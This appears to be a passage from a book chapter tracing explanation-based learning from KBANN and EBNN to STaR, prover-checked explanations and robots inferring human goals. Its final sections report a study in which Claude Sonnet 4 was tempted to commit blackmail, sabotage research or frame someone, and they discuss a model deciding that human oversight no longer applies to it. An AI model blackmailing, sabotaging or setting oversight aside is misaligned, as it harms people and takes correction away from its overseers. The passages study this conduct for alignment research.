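It was much worse to reverse conditions, so that the theory required a letter to be absent where it should have been present. With about 30 percent of the conditions reversed, having the theory was worse than having none. Deleting rules also hurt, and KBANN kept its advantage only while no more than about 10 percent were missing. Towell and Shavlik advise including anything that might be relevant, but leaving out a rule that would be completely false.

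A weak theory can also become a burden as data accumulate. In another experiment, the programs looked for splice junctions, the points where a cell cuts out unneeded stretches of genetic material. The theory classified 61 percent of the 3,190 examples correctly, mostly by classifying sequences as containing neither of the two types of junction. It recognized 40 percent of one type and 3 percent of the other.

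With few examples, even this theory reduced the error rate by about 20 percentage points. With the largest training sets, of more than 2,000 examples, KBANN did about two points worse than an ordinary network. Towell and Shavlik suggest that the theory may have kept the network from finding a better solution that was very different from the rules.

### Why the field moved on

By the mid-1990s, machine learning had turned largely to statistical methods. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, a history column in Communications of the ACM, argues that neural networks did not drive AI's initial shift toward probability. Enthusiasm for AI had peaked in the 1980s with expert systems, which, like EBL, depended on handwritten rules.

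Neither explanation-based learning (EBL) nor similarity-based learning simply defeated the other. In *Unifying Themes in Empirical and Explanation-Based Learning*, Langley (1989) argued that the gap between them was much smaller than people believed, and that it looked larger partly because of rhetoric and because the two sides measured success differently. EBL researchers usually measured speed, while similarity-based researchers measured accuracy on new examples.

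Many EBL researchers moved to other methods gradually. The Texas group says its work on EBL led to theory revision, which in turn led to work with probabilities. Mooney and Shavlik recall that critics had long objected that logical theories could not handle uncertainty. Later programs therefore revised rules that carried degrees of confidence, or Bayesian networks, which represent how some facts change the probability of others. Mooney and Shavlik acknowledge that theory revision never had the lasting impact of some other research from that period.

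*Learning and Reasoning* (Dietterich, 2003) attributes the separation of learning from reasoning to computational, statistical and engineering constraints. EBL had run into all three, but they have different implications for the method.

The engineering problem was how much work it took to write a domain theory. GENESIS could not explain a kidnapping for revenge without a rule about revenge, even if its reasoning was sound. Someone had to write that rule, and thousands like it, before the program could read ordinary stories. Rajamoney and DeJong thought it virtually impossible to supply just the right knowledge for a complex domain. Langley and Simon's *Applications of Machine Learning and Rule Induction* (1995) presented machine learning as a way to build the knowledge bases of expert systems automatically, but EBL needed much of that knowledge before it could start.

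Other difficulties would have remained even if domain theories had taken no effort to build. PRODIGY had exact theories of its small domains, yet some of the rules it learned slowed it down. The promoter theory had a different defect. It consisted of only 14 rules from published research, and its accuracy rose from 50 to 93 percent without any additional rules. But a proof either succeeds or fails, so a sequence with nine of ten expected letters counts for no more than one with none. The programs that got the most out of the theory used it as evidence to weigh against examples instead of as premises for proofs, and they learned from more than one example.

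The experiments suggest that the balance between theory and data mattered more than any single defect in the theory. A rough theory helped a great deal when a program had 15 examples and did slight harm when it had 2,000 or more. As researchers acquired larger datasets, they had less reason to write a theory. But the experiments measured how many examples a theory saved, not how much labor. To compare the labor, someone would have to record the hours spent writing and correcting the rules and the hours spent collecting and classifying the examples.

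Learning programs continued to use explanations, but in a supporting role. In 1996 Tara Estlin and Mooney described SCOPE, which learned search control rules for a planner. They had found that EBL alone often produced complicated rules that slowed planning down. SCOPE used explanations to narrow down the conditions to consider, then chose among them by induction from examples. It made planning significantly faster in two domains.

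## Explaining with knowledge that was itself learned

Having to write a domain theory by hand was one of the main drawbacks of explanation-based learning (EBL). In the early 1990s, Tom Mitchell and Sebastian Thrun tried having the program learn its theory from experience. Their paper *Explanation-Based Neural Network Learning for Robot Control* describes EBNN, a method in which neural networks replace if-then rules.

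### Fitting slopes as well as values

Suppose a robot has to learn to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. From earlier practice, it has a network for each of its actions that predicts how the action will change its situation. These networks are its domain theory. The robot now needs a new function that estimates how good each action is in each situation. After every attempt, it takes three steps:

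1. *Explain.* It uses the old networks to predict, after the fact, each step of the attempt and the final reward.
2. *Analyze.* It calculates how much the reward would have changed if each feature of each situation had been slightly different.
3. *Learn.* It adjusts the new function to fit both the observed reward and these rates of change.

The rates of change are derivatives, or slopes. The robot finds them by working backwards through the attempt and multiplying the slopes of successive steps. If the reward rises by 0.5 for each unit of a feature before the last action, and that feature rises by 0.4 for each unit of another feature one action earlier, then the reward rises by 0.2 for each unit of the earlier feature. Goal regression also works backwards through an explanation, but it produces conditions that either hold or don't, while EBNN produces numbers. A slope near zero means that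 a feature hardly matters.

Training reduces this quantity, added up over all the examples:

```
loss = (prediction − observed value)²
       + μ × sum over features of
             (slope of prediction − slope from explanation)²
```

The first part is the usual error for a neural network. The second penalizes differences between the function's slopes and those in the explanation, and *μ* sets the weight of this penalty.

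In an invented example, a robot starts 2 meters from the goal, on a floor with a brightness of 0.5, and the attempt earns a value of 0.8. The explanation gives a slope of −0.3 for distance and 0 for brightness. Two candidate functions fit the observed value perfectly:

| Candidate | Prediction | Slope for distance | Slope for brightness | Loss if μ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + brightness | 0.8 | 0 | 1 | 0.09 + 1 = 1.09 |
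| 1.4 − 0.3 × distance | 0.8 | −0.3 | 0 | 0 |

A learner that used only values could not choose between them. The slopes support the second, which predicts a value of 0.5 from 3 meters away, regardless of the floor's brightness.

Deep learning researchers later used a similar loss. *Sobolev Training for Neural Networks* (2017) reports that networks fitted to both values and derivatives made smaller errors and needed less data. The derivatives there come from the function the network is supposed to learn, whereas EBNN estimates them from networks that may be wrong.

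### Discounting a poor explanation

EBNN therefore gives less weight to slopes from unreliable explanations. It compares each predicted situation with what actually happened:

```
accuracy of a step = 1 − (prediction error / maximum prediction error)
```

For a situation *n* steps before the end, *μ* is the product of the accuracies of those *n* steps. If the last three steps have accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, the slopes are weighted by 0.9 one step from the end, 0.72 at two steps and 0.65 at three. Longer explanations get less weight because errors can build up over the steps.

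Mitchell and Thrun tested this on a simulated robot with five actions. They prepared nine domain theories of different quality by training the action networks on between 5 and 8,192 examples each. EBNN learned to reach the goal from fewer attempts than a learner without a theory, and better theories helped more. With the worst theories, it did about as well as the learner without one. They repeated the experiment without the discount to show how much this robustness depended on it. The simulation had no sensor noise and every action had a predictable result, which made it an easy setting for a method that relies on prediction. Mitchell and Thrun also mention a successful test on a real robot but give no figures.

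The discount can fail because a network can predict the right value and still have the wrong slope. In the invented example, the function based on brightness predicts 0.8 exactly. If that function were the domain theory, EBNN would give it full weight and learn that brightness matters. Mitchell and Thrun call the discount a heuristic and leave open how generally it works.

Because the action networks do not depend on the reward, a robot can reuse them for a different task. KBANN, by contrast, builds its theory into the network it is training.

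### Recognizing a shoe from one picture

In *Learning One More Thing*, Thrun and Mitchell (1994) also applied EBNN to a robot that has to recognize objects with a camera. They trained a network on pictures of a bottle, a hat, a hammer, a can and a book to judge whether two pictures show the same object. This network became the domain theory for learning to tell a shoe from a pair of sunglasses. Its slopes indicate which differences matter. If the lighting often changes, for example, the slopes for brightness should be close to zero and those for color should be large.

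The theory judged pairs of pictures correctly 79.5 percent of the time for the familiar objects and 67 percent of the time for the new ones. Guessing would be correct 50 percent of the time.

Thrun, in *Is Learning The n-th Thing Any Easier Than Learning The First?*, compared several ways of using the five earlier objects. The table gives the percentage of new pictures that three of the methods classified correctly, averaged over 100 experiments:

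| Method | One picture of each new object | 20 training pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network, without the earlier objects | 59.7% | 88.4% |
| Direct use of the "same object" network | 75.2% | 87.3% |
| EBNN | 74.8% | 90.8% |

With one picture of each object, EBNN did much better than the ordinary network but no better than the method that used the "same object" network directly. The early advantage therefore came from experience with other objects, and analyzing slopes added nothing. With 20 pictures, EBNN scored highest, perhaps because the observed values could by then correct misleading slopes.

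### Explanations as evidence

Gerald DeJong kept using theories people had written but stopped treating them as certain. In *Toward Robust Real-World Inference*, he combines evidence from an expert's description of a subject with evidence from observation. In an encyclopedia entry, DeJong and Lim (2017) call this approach "modern EBL" and say its domain theory may be imperfect and incomplete.

Sun and DeJong (2005), in *Explanation-Augmented SVM*, applied the idea to support vector machines, statistical classifiers that separate two classes by the widest possible margin. In the simplest case, the classifier multiplies an example's features *x* by a set of weights *w*, adds up the results, and compares the total with a threshold. An explanation specifies which features matter. The program makes a copy of the example, *v*, in which all the other features are zero. If the explanation is right,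 the example and its copy should get the same score, so the program looks for weights that classify the examples correctly and minimize:

```
½ × ‖w‖² + Q × sum over examples of |w·x − w·v|
```

The first part widens the margin, and the second penalizes disagreement with the explanations. *Q* represents confidence in the theory. The program chooses *Q* by cross-validation, training with several values and keeping the one that works best on held-out examples.

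Sun and DeJong tested the method on handwritten Chinese characters, with only 200 examples of each. They chose ten characters from three groups of lookalikes, which gave 45 pairs to tell apart. Experts said which strokes distinguish the two characters in a pair. The program located those strokes in each image and treated the remaining pixels as unimportant.

Explanations reduced errors on the 12 pairs of similar characters, whatever the number of training examples, but made almost no difference on the 33 pairs of dissimilar characters. Lim, Wang and DeJong (2007), in *Explanation-Based Feature Construction*, likewise found that features built from explanations worked particularly well on the hardest pairs.

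The researchers then replaced the experts' explanations with random ones, and with reversed ones that marked the important pixels as unimportant. Neither change did much harm. A proof from a theory this bad would have produced a useless rule, but cross-validation can reduce *Q* until the theory has almost no effect. However, this requires enough labeled examples to test the theory, so it doesn't meet the original aim of learning from one example.

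### Training on reasoning that reached the right answer

GENESIS needed handwritten rules about motives, whereas a language model learns about motives from text. In this respect, the model serves as a domain theory that nobody had to write. However, people can't read through its rules and object to one, and it produces stated reasons instead of proofs.

In 2022 Eric Zelikman and colleagues introduced STaR ("Self-Taught Reasoner"), which trains a language model on reasoning the model has written itself. Lin, Hofmann and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?*, used a version that works as follows:

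1. The model makes four attempts at each training problem, writing out its reasoning each time.
2. The program discards every attempt with a wrong answer and picks one of the remaining attempts at random.
3. If all four attempts fail, the model tries again with the correct answer as a hint.
4. The program trains the original model on the reasoning it has kept.
5. The newly trained model writes a fresh set of reasoning, and the cycle repeats, ten times in all.

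In 2022, a model trained with STaR correctly answered 72.5 percent of the questions on a common-sense test, compared with 60 percent for the same model trained only on the answers.

The steps resemble those of explanation-based generalization (EBG), but the requirements are much weaker:

| Step | EBG | STaR |
|---|---|---|
| Start | An example of the target concept | A problem with its correct answer |
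| Explain | Prove that the example fits the concept | Write reasoning that ends in an answer |
| Check | Every step must follow from the theory | Only the answer must be right |
| Generalize | Goal regression finds the conditions for a rule | Training adjusts the model's weights |
| Reuse | The rule applies wherever its conditions hold | The model writes new reasoning for each problem |

The hint in step 3 has the same purpose as DeJong and Mooney's observed solutions, since it is easier to explain a known answer than to find one. But a language model can write a plausible argument for almost any answer it is given, including false ones that a sound theory could not prove.

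Even without a hint, checking the answer is a weak test of the reasoning. A model guessing at random on a five-option question has a 59 percent chance of being right at least once in four attempts.

Bad reasoning can also give the right answer for a whole class of problems. Suppose a recipe has three steps that take 20, 10 and 5 minutes, and each must wait for the one before. A model that adds up all the times gets the correct answer, 35 minutes. If the first two steps can happen at the same time, the recipe takes 25 minutes, but the same reasoning still gives 35. STaR would keep the first recipe's reasoning as a good example. EBG would have to use the order of the steps in its proof, so its rule would apply only to recipes in which each step must wait for the one before.

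### Later training methods

Later systems replaced STaR's filter with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, learned mainly through GRPO. In the version that Lin and colleagues use, a model makes 16 attempts at each problem. An attempt gets a reward of 1 if its answer is correct and in the right format, and 0 otherwise. Training makes the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely, so the model also learns from failures, which STaR throws away. The reward still doesn't depend on how the model reached its answer.

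DeepSeek addressed this gap in November 2025 with DeepSeekMath-V2. The company trained one model to grade the steps of a mathematical proof and rewarded another for writing proofs that got good grades. This brings the check closer to EBG's, although the grader is itself learned and can make mistakes.

### Does a procedure carry over to a new format?

A program that has really learned a procedure should be able to use it when the same problem looks different. Lin and colleagues tested this with planning problems like the recipe. Each problem gives a set of steps, how long they take and which must come first, and the task is to find the shortest possible total time. The researchers wrote every problem in ordinary English, as a graph of the connections between steps, and as computer code. The same procedure solves all three versions by finding the longest chain of steps that must happen in order.

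The researchers trained small models from three families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on 1,364 problems in one form and tested them on 225 problems in all three forms. They used four training methods, including STaR and GRPO. Models usually improved greatly on the form they had trained on, but none of the methods reliably carried the procedure over to the other forms. A model trained only on graphs answered questions in English by simply adding up all the times.

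Training in two stages worked better. The table shows how a model with 1.5 billion parameters did on the English problems after 80 steps of GRPO:

| Training | Correct answers in English |
|---|---|
| 40 steps on graphs, then 40 on English | 78.2% |
| 80 steps on English | 69.8% |
| 40 steps on English, then 40 on graphs | 43.1% |

After the two-stage training, the model compared several chains of steps, while the model trained only on English often used just one. The two-stage model matched the score of GPT-4o, a much larger model from 2024 with no special training for the task. But starting with code instead of graphs made the model worse than training on English alone, apparently because it had learned little from the code.

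Lin and colleagues left out larger models because those already did fairly well on the task. The results are therefore evidence about these training methods in small models, but little evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. Lin and colleagues also contrast the models with people, who they say can transfer a procedure after minimal exposure. The experiments with the fortress and the tumor suggest that people often can't without a hint.

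### Does one model's reasoning persuade another?

An explanation in EBL works for any program that has the same rules. Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, asked whether written reasoning also works for models other than the one that produced it. They took reasoning from one model, used another to remove any statement of the answer, and gave the rest to five models (1.5 to 32 billion parameters) in place of their own reasoning.

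With shared reasoning, pairs of models gave the same answer 66 percent of the time on 100 medical calculations, up from 25 percent. On a second test, in which models had to work out an instruction from examples, agreement rose from 54 to 62 percent.

Much of the agreement on the medical problems was on wrong answers. None of the sources of reasoning raised the models' average accuracy above 40 percent, so at least 26 of the 66 percentage points of agreement must be shared mistakes. The effect on each model depended on where the reasoning came from. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b got 43 percent of the calculations right with its own reasoning but only 24 percent with reasoning from the smallest model. The smallest model improved from 14 to 26 percent with reasoning from gpt-oss-20b.

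Pal and colleagues also used GRPO to train two more models, a small DeepSeek model and a Llama model, on the medical problems. They gave the five readers each model's reasoning from before and after training. With the DeepSeek model's reasoning, agreement among the readers rose from 11 to 39 percent, but their accuracy stayed at about 30 percent. Rewarding correct answers had made its reasoning more convincing to other models but no more useful to them. With the Llama model's reasoning, both agreement and accuracy rose.

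Reasoning may still give away the answer after the stated answer is removed. In a medical calculation, it may contain all the arithmetic except the last line, so another model can reach the same answer by finishing the sum. Agreement then shows that the models can follow the text, but not that they would accept the same method for another patient.

### Checking explanations with a prover

Another approach is to translate a model's stated reasons into logic and test them with a prover, a program that checks or constructs formal proofs. Xin Quan, Marco Valentino and colleagues did this in 2024 with their system Explanation-Refiner. A language model explains why one sentence follows from another and translates the explanation into formal statements. The prover Isabelle then tries to derive the conclusion. If it fails, the system identifies the failed step, and the model revises the explanation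 and tries again.

With GPT-4 as the language model, the share of explanations that passed rose from 36 to 84 percent on the easiest of three sets of problems, and from 2 to 37 percent on the hardest. The starting figures were low because a reasonable-sounding explanation is rarely a complete proof, and a model often leaves out a premise that any reader would supply.

When an explanation passes, the conclusion follows from the formal premises, which is the guarantee EBG gives, but the premises may still be false. If the model generates the premise that anything with a handle is easy to drink from, Isabelle will accept a proof that a pail with a suitcase handle is a cup. The revisions can make this worse, because the quickest way to repair a failed proof may be to add a false premise. If two premises contradict each other, a prover can derive any conclusion from them.

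The translation can also go wrong. A model might turn "most birds fly" into a formal statement that all birds fly, and the proof would then be about a different claim from the one in the text. Quan and colleagues published a version in 2025 designed to lose less of the meaning in translation, but Isabelle can't check the translation because it can't reason about the original sentences.

Mathematics largely avoids the problem of false premises. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which the company described in *Nature* in November 2025, learns from proofs that a checker called Lean has accepted. Lean allows only fixed axioms and theorems already proved from them, so the model can't add a convenient assumption. People still have to make sure that the formal statement means what they intended. If it does, a correct result requires valid reasoning, which STaR's check could not ensure.

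No such list of axioms exists for cups, recipes or kidnappers. A formal proof is still useful in these domains because it shows exactly which premises the conclusion depends on, so a person can check those few premises without examining everything else the model might generate about the subject.

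## Learning a person's goals from explanations

Explanation-based learning (EBL) starts from a target concept that someone has already defined, such as "safe to stack". A program trying to learn what a person wants has no such definition. It can watch the person act and listen to their reasons, but it can't prove that an action serves a goal until it has a goal to test.

Earlier programs got their goals from people. GENESIS started with a list of things that everyone wants, and LEAP had the circuit's specification. In 1986, Mitchell and colleagues listed the origin of the target concept as an open problem and mentioned an attempt by one of them, Smadar Kedar-Cabelli, to solve it.

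### What a cup is for

In *Purpose-Directed Analogy*, Kedar-Cabelli (1985) proposed deriving an object's definition from its purpose. To have a hot drink, a person must pour the liquid into a cup, keep it there, grasp the cup, pick it up and drink. Each step requires something of the cup, and these requirements together define "hot cup". A ceramic mug meets them with its open top, watertight insulating material, flat bottom, handle and light weight. A styrofoam cup has no handle, but its conical shape makes it easy to grasp, so it fits the same definition.

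A cup for display has to meet different requirements from one for drinking. A cracked antique might make a good ornament, though nobody could drink from it. Kedar-Cabelli (1987), in *Formulating Concepts According to Purpose*, described a working system that could derive a different definition of a cup for each purpose.

The 1985 design assumed that an object has one purpose and that a person supplies it. This made the programmer's job easier, because "for drinking hot liquids" is simpler to write than a full definition of a cup. But someone still had to supply the purpose. If a robot sees a person reach for a cup on a high shelf, it still has to find out whether they want a drink or are dusting the shelf.

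### "It might spill"

Suppose a household robot sees someone move a mug of coffee away from a laptop and say "it might spill". The robot's domain theory includes these rules:

```
Spill rule     if open(c) and holds(c, l) and liquid(l) and near(c, d)
               then may-wet(c, d)

Damage rule    if may-wet(c, d) and electronic(d)
               then may-ruin(c, d)

Value rule     if may-ruin(c, d) and values(p, d)
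               then wants-apart(p, c, d)
```

The target concept, wants-apart(*p*, *c*, *d*), means that person *p* wants container *c* kept away from object *d*. The robot can see that the mug is open, contains coffee and is near the laptop. It can't see that the person values the laptop, so it assumes this. Working back through the proof gives a general rule:

```
if    open(c) and holds(c, l) and liquid(l) and near(c, d)
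and   electronic(d) and values(p, d)
then  wants-apart(p, c, d)
```

The robot has learned from one remark to move a glass of water away from a phone but to leave an empty mug or a sealed bottle where it is. The color of the mug and the type of drink don't affect what it does.

However, the person mentioned only the spill. The robot itself supplied the premises that liquids ruin electronics and that the person wants the laptop to keep working. With other premises, it would have learned a different rule. The table shows what it would do with an open drink in three new places, if the person values both the router and the passport:

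| What the robot assumes | Beside a router on a shelf | Beside a passport on a shelf | Beside children playing with plastic bricks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liquids ruin electronics | Move it | Leave it | Leave it |
| Liquids ruin electronics and paper | Move it | Move it | Leave it |
| The person wants to finish the drink, and busy hands knock mugs over | Leave it | Leave it | Move it |

All three sets of assumptions explain why the person moved the mug and what they said. The remark can help the robot choose a proof, but the robot can't tell from the proof that one of its premises is false.

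### Growing confident in the wrong goal

The robot could instead use probabilities to choose between goals, as in the example of ransom and revenge. Suppose it starts with two possible goals, protecting electronics and saving the drink, and considers them equally likely. But the person wants to keep stains off an old wooden desk, which is neither of these.

Over the next few days, the person gives more reasons for moving drinks, such as "that one drips" and "it's too full". The robot estimates that someone protecting electronics would give a reason of this kind 30 percent of the time, and someone saving the drink 15 percent of the time. After *n* such reasons, the probability it gives to protecting electronics is:

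```
(0.5 × 0.3ⁿ) / (0.5 × 0.3ⁿ + 0.5 × 0.15ⁿ)  =  2ⁿ / (2ⁿ + 1)
```

The last two columns of the table show the results with protecting the desk added to the list of goals. They are based on equal starting probabilities for all three goals and a 60 percent chance that someone protecting a desk would give such a reason.

| Reasons heard | Electronics (desk not on the list) | Electronics (desk on the list) | Desk (on the list) |
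|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 67% | 29% | 57% |
| 3 | 89% | 11% | 88% |
| 5 | 97% | 3% | 97% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 99.9% |

After five reasons, the robot assigns a 97 percent probability to the wrong goal, so it will carry the coffee away from the laptop and put it down on the bare wood. The same reasons would have given the right goal a 97 percent probability if the desk had been on the list. The calculation only compares the listed goals, and their probabilities must add up to 100 percent, so evidence against one always counts in favor of the other.

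### Noticing that no goal fits

One solution is to check whether the leading goal explains the evidence well, in addition to whether it explains it better than the alternatives. If someone protecting electronics would name a device in 40 percent of their reasons, the chance that ten reasons would all fail to mention one is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 percent. A result this unlikely should make the robot doubt its list of candidate goals.

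Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, gave a robot arm a check of this kind. Each possible goal assigns a cost to every movement, and the robot assumes that people tend to choose movements with low costs:

```
probability of a movement  ∝  e^(−β × cost)
```

A high *β* means the person's movements serve the goal closely, and a *β* of zero means they are random with respect to it. Programmers usually fix *β* in advance, but Bobu and colleagues had the robot estimate it along with the goal. If the estimated *β* is low for every goal on the list, the right goal is probably missing.

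Twelve people guided the arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a cupboard to a table, past a laptop. When the researchers asked them to keep the cup away from the laptop, a goal on the robot's list, the robot had high confidence in that goal in 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When the researchers asked them to keep the cup away from their own bodies, a goal not on the list, the robot had low confidence in every goal it had.

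The check failed for some demonstrations when people started from a different position. Some paths that avoided the person's body also happened to avoid the laptop, and from these the robot wrongly concluded, with high confidence, that the goal was to avoid the laptop. Other people ignored the laptop and took a short path, which left the robot unsure. With all 12 demonstrations combined, its confidence stayed fairly low. The robot therefore needed examples in which the two goals required different movements.

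In a separate study, 12 people corrected the arm by pushing it as it moved. The robot learned less from a push that did not seem to fit any goal on its list. When people were correcting something on the list, this method did as well as a standard one. When they were correcting something else, the robot's behavior ended up significantly closer to what they wanted than it did with the standard method, though the robot still couldn't learn the missing goal. In a survey, people's ratings of the two methods differed significantly on unwanted changes, but not on how well the robot understood or completed the task.

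A longer list of goals makes an omission less likely but also harder to notice. Bobu and colleagues point out that when a robot can represent more goals, one of them is more likely to fit a given action fairly well, and the robot may mistake the remaining mismatch for human error.

The robot could also ask the person. "Are you worried about the laptop?" is a poor question, because the owner of the desk doesn't want coffee on the laptop either and will probably say yes. "What would it damage?" is better because the answer can be something the robot hasn't thought of. The robot could also put the mug on the desk, far from the laptop, and see whether the person moves it again.

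If the person answers "the wood", the robot has to add a new goal. It needs a way to recognize bare wood and a rule about what coffee does to it. A language model can supply the rule, but the robot still has to distinguish oak from laminate using its camera.

### Goals and irrationality

These methods assume that people's actions usually serve their goals. Armstrong and Mindermann proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that a learner needs some assumption like this to infer a person's goals, even if it knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

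They describe a person as a combination of two things. The reward function *R* represents what the person wants. The planner *p* represents how the person turns wants into actions, including any mistakes and biases. An observer sees only the resulting behavior, *p*(*R*), and many combinations produce the same behavior. For the person with the mug, they include:

| What the person wants | How the person chooses actions |
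|---|---|
| A working laptop | Fairly sensibly, with some human biases |
| A ruined laptop | By consistently doing the opposite of what would help |
| Nothing | By habit, whatever the goal |
| To perform exactly the actions they perform | By always taking the most rewarding action |

Because all four accounts predict the same behavior everywhere, further observation can't separate them.

Choosing the simplest account doesn't help either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an account's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that can generate it. The last two accounts need little more than a description of the behavior itself, so they are among the simplest possible. The second is about as simple as the first, since a program can turn one into the other by reversing both parts. The first has to specify the person's biases in detail, such as how much an irrelevant number affects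 what they will pay for chocolate. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this makes the sensible account more complex than the strange ones, but they conjecture this rather than prove it.

A learner therefore needs assumptions, called normative assumptions, about what people are likely to want and what counts as acting sensibly. People must share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about one another's motives. One such assumption in Bobu and colleagues' formula is that people tend to choose movements that serve their goals.

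Stated reasons alone don't settle what a person wants, because speaking is also behavior and can fit opposite goals. Someone who wanted to ruin the laptop but always acted against their own wishes would also say "It might spill." But if a learner assumes that people usually mean what they say and know why they act, it can use a stated reason to distinguish between goals that fit the action equally well.

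The assumption that people know why they act is only partly true. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's accounts of their values change with the order of the questions, and that some people change their minds about which choice is rational after hearing an argument. A learner's actions can also affect the evidence. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, a system shows people manipulative advertisements and then concludes from their purchases that they really like the products. A robot that asks leading questions could draw wrong conclusions in the same way.

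### Learning what matters from what people say

Recent experiments show how much a short reason can help a learner that makes these assumptions. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that has to pick up a box big enough for toys. A person compares pairs of robot movements and always prefers the one that picks up a large red box to the one that picks up a small blue box. The robot can't tell whether size or color matters, so it might later choose a small red box over a large blue one.

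Their method, ReCouPLe, also uses the person's reason, such as "because it picks up the large box". It represents each movement as a list of numbers, *v*, and uses a language model to turn the reason into another list, *u*. It then finds the part of *v* that points in the same direction as *u*:

```
part that matches the reason  =  ((v · u) / (u · u)) × u
```

Training encourages this part to account for the person's choice. In a simplified example, the first number in each list is size and the second is redness. The large red box is (1, 1), the small blue box is (0, 0), and the reason is (1, 0). The parts that match the reason are (1, 0) for the red box and (0, 0) for the blue box, so the difference in size, not color, explains the choice. In the real system the numbers have no such labels, and the robot has to learn to represent movements so that they correspond to reasons.

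ReCouPLe predicted people's preferences up to 1.5 times as accurately as other methods when misleading features such as color changed. It also did up to twice as well on new tasks, because reasons such as "avoids collisions" apply to many tasks.

The robot learns from the reason which feature matters, as it would from a proof in EBL, but not why it matters. A person who wants to store toys has no use for a large box that is already full of books. To work that out, the robot would need to know the purpose and have a theory of storage, as in Kedar-Cabelli's definition of a cup.

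People's instructions can also be too vague to act on. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) uses a robot arm that delivers a coffee mug near a table, a laptop and a person. Someone guides the arm along a curved path and says "Stay away", without saying from what. A language model compares this path with the shortest one and infers what the person meant, for example "Stay away from the laptop". Another model then picks out the relevant numbers from the 19 that describe the scene. Training penalizes the robot if changes in the other numbers affect its estimate of how good a situation is.

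This method performed up to 15 percent better than earlier ones that learned from language and demonstrations, and needed as little as about a fifth of the data. But the simulated people's preferences all came from the same five features, such as the distance from the laptop and the angle of the mug. A person could seek, avoid or ignore each feature, which gives 242 possible preferences, excluding the case of ignoring all five. The simulations therefore tested whether the robot could choose among goals its designers had anticipated, but not what it would do if the person cared about something else, such as stains on the wood.

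*Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a similar idea to robots that must balance efficiency against qualities such as safety and smoothness. People give a reason for each preference they label, and training on these reasons helped the robot balance these goals better.

### Giving a language model reasons

Developers of language models face a similar choice between showing a model what to do and telling it why. In January 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a new constitution that it uses in training. The previous version was a list of separate principles, while the new one keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases but mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways. For example, Anthropic asks Claude to prioritize not undermining appropriate human oversight, and explains that current models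 may be mistaken or have flawed values without knowing it.

Knowing the reason for a rule can help a model extend it to unforeseen cases. It can also suggest exceptions, as DeJong found when the cause of the splintered plywood led to the opposite advice for a different saw. Such exceptions are useful in carpentry, but they are risky when the rule concerns human oversight of the model. A model that wrongly judged its own values to be sound might conclude that the reason for oversight no longer applied. Firm rules limit the damage from such a mistake.

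Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested whether reasons improve training. They put Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations that tempted it to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, and measured how often it gave in. They then trained copies of the model on different kinds of examples:

| Training examples | Rate of misconduct |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
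| An AI resists similar temptations | 15% |
| An AI resists similar temptations and discusses its values | about 3% |
| The same, with about three times as much text | about 1% |
| An AI advises people who face ethical dilemmas | about 1% |
| The same advice, without a final rewrite to match the constitution | 19% |

Thousands of examples of good behavior had only a small effect, even though they closely resembled the test. Adding the reasons had a much larger effect. In the advice examples, a person faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice, yet these examples worked as well as the largest set of temptations with about one twenty-eighth of the text. The model trained on advice also did best in a broader assessment of misaligned behavior, so the improvement extended beyond the three temptations.

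In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail.

These results are good evidence that this kind of training generalizes better than examples of good behavior alone, but weaker evidence that the reasons themselves made the difference. The researchers got the model to discuss its values by giving it instructions, such as to oppose deception and to leave final decisions to humans, and these instructions may have improved its answers in other ways. A stricter test would keep each action the same and replace its reason with an irrelevant one of equal length. Sun and DeJong ran a similar control, replacing experts' explanations of Chinese characters with random ones.

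A model can also learn what its developers want without adopting it as a goal. After training on the constitution, models answered differently when asked what "Claude" believes than when asked what "you" believe. Kutasov and colleagues still found this gap in Claude Opus 4.5, a later model.

### Broad knowledge and hidden premises

The optimistic view is that language models largely solve the problem of the missing goal. A model's vast training text includes people worrying about laptops, passports, desks and wasted coffee, so the right goal is much more likely to be among those it considers. On this view, a short reason works because the model shares enough background knowledge with the speaker to supply the premises that people leave out, which is why a two-word instruction was enough for the robot with the mug.

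The skeptical view is that the same knowledge makes mistakes harder to see. A person could notice that the robot's three rules about spills don't mention wood, but can't check a language model that way. A model that can generate a motive for almost any action will also rarely output that no goal fits, the warning sign that Bobu and colleagues' robot relied on.

The experiments support the optimistic view for ordinary goals, where the model's assumptions are usually right. They provide little evidence about people with unusual goals, because the robot studies tested only preferences based on features the researchers had chosen. A learner with the wrong goal may also behave perfectly for a long time. As long as the laptop sits on the wooden desk and the robot takes every mug to the kitchen, protecting the laptop and protecting the desk require the same action, so the owner finds out which goal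 the robot has learned only when the laptop is somewhere else.
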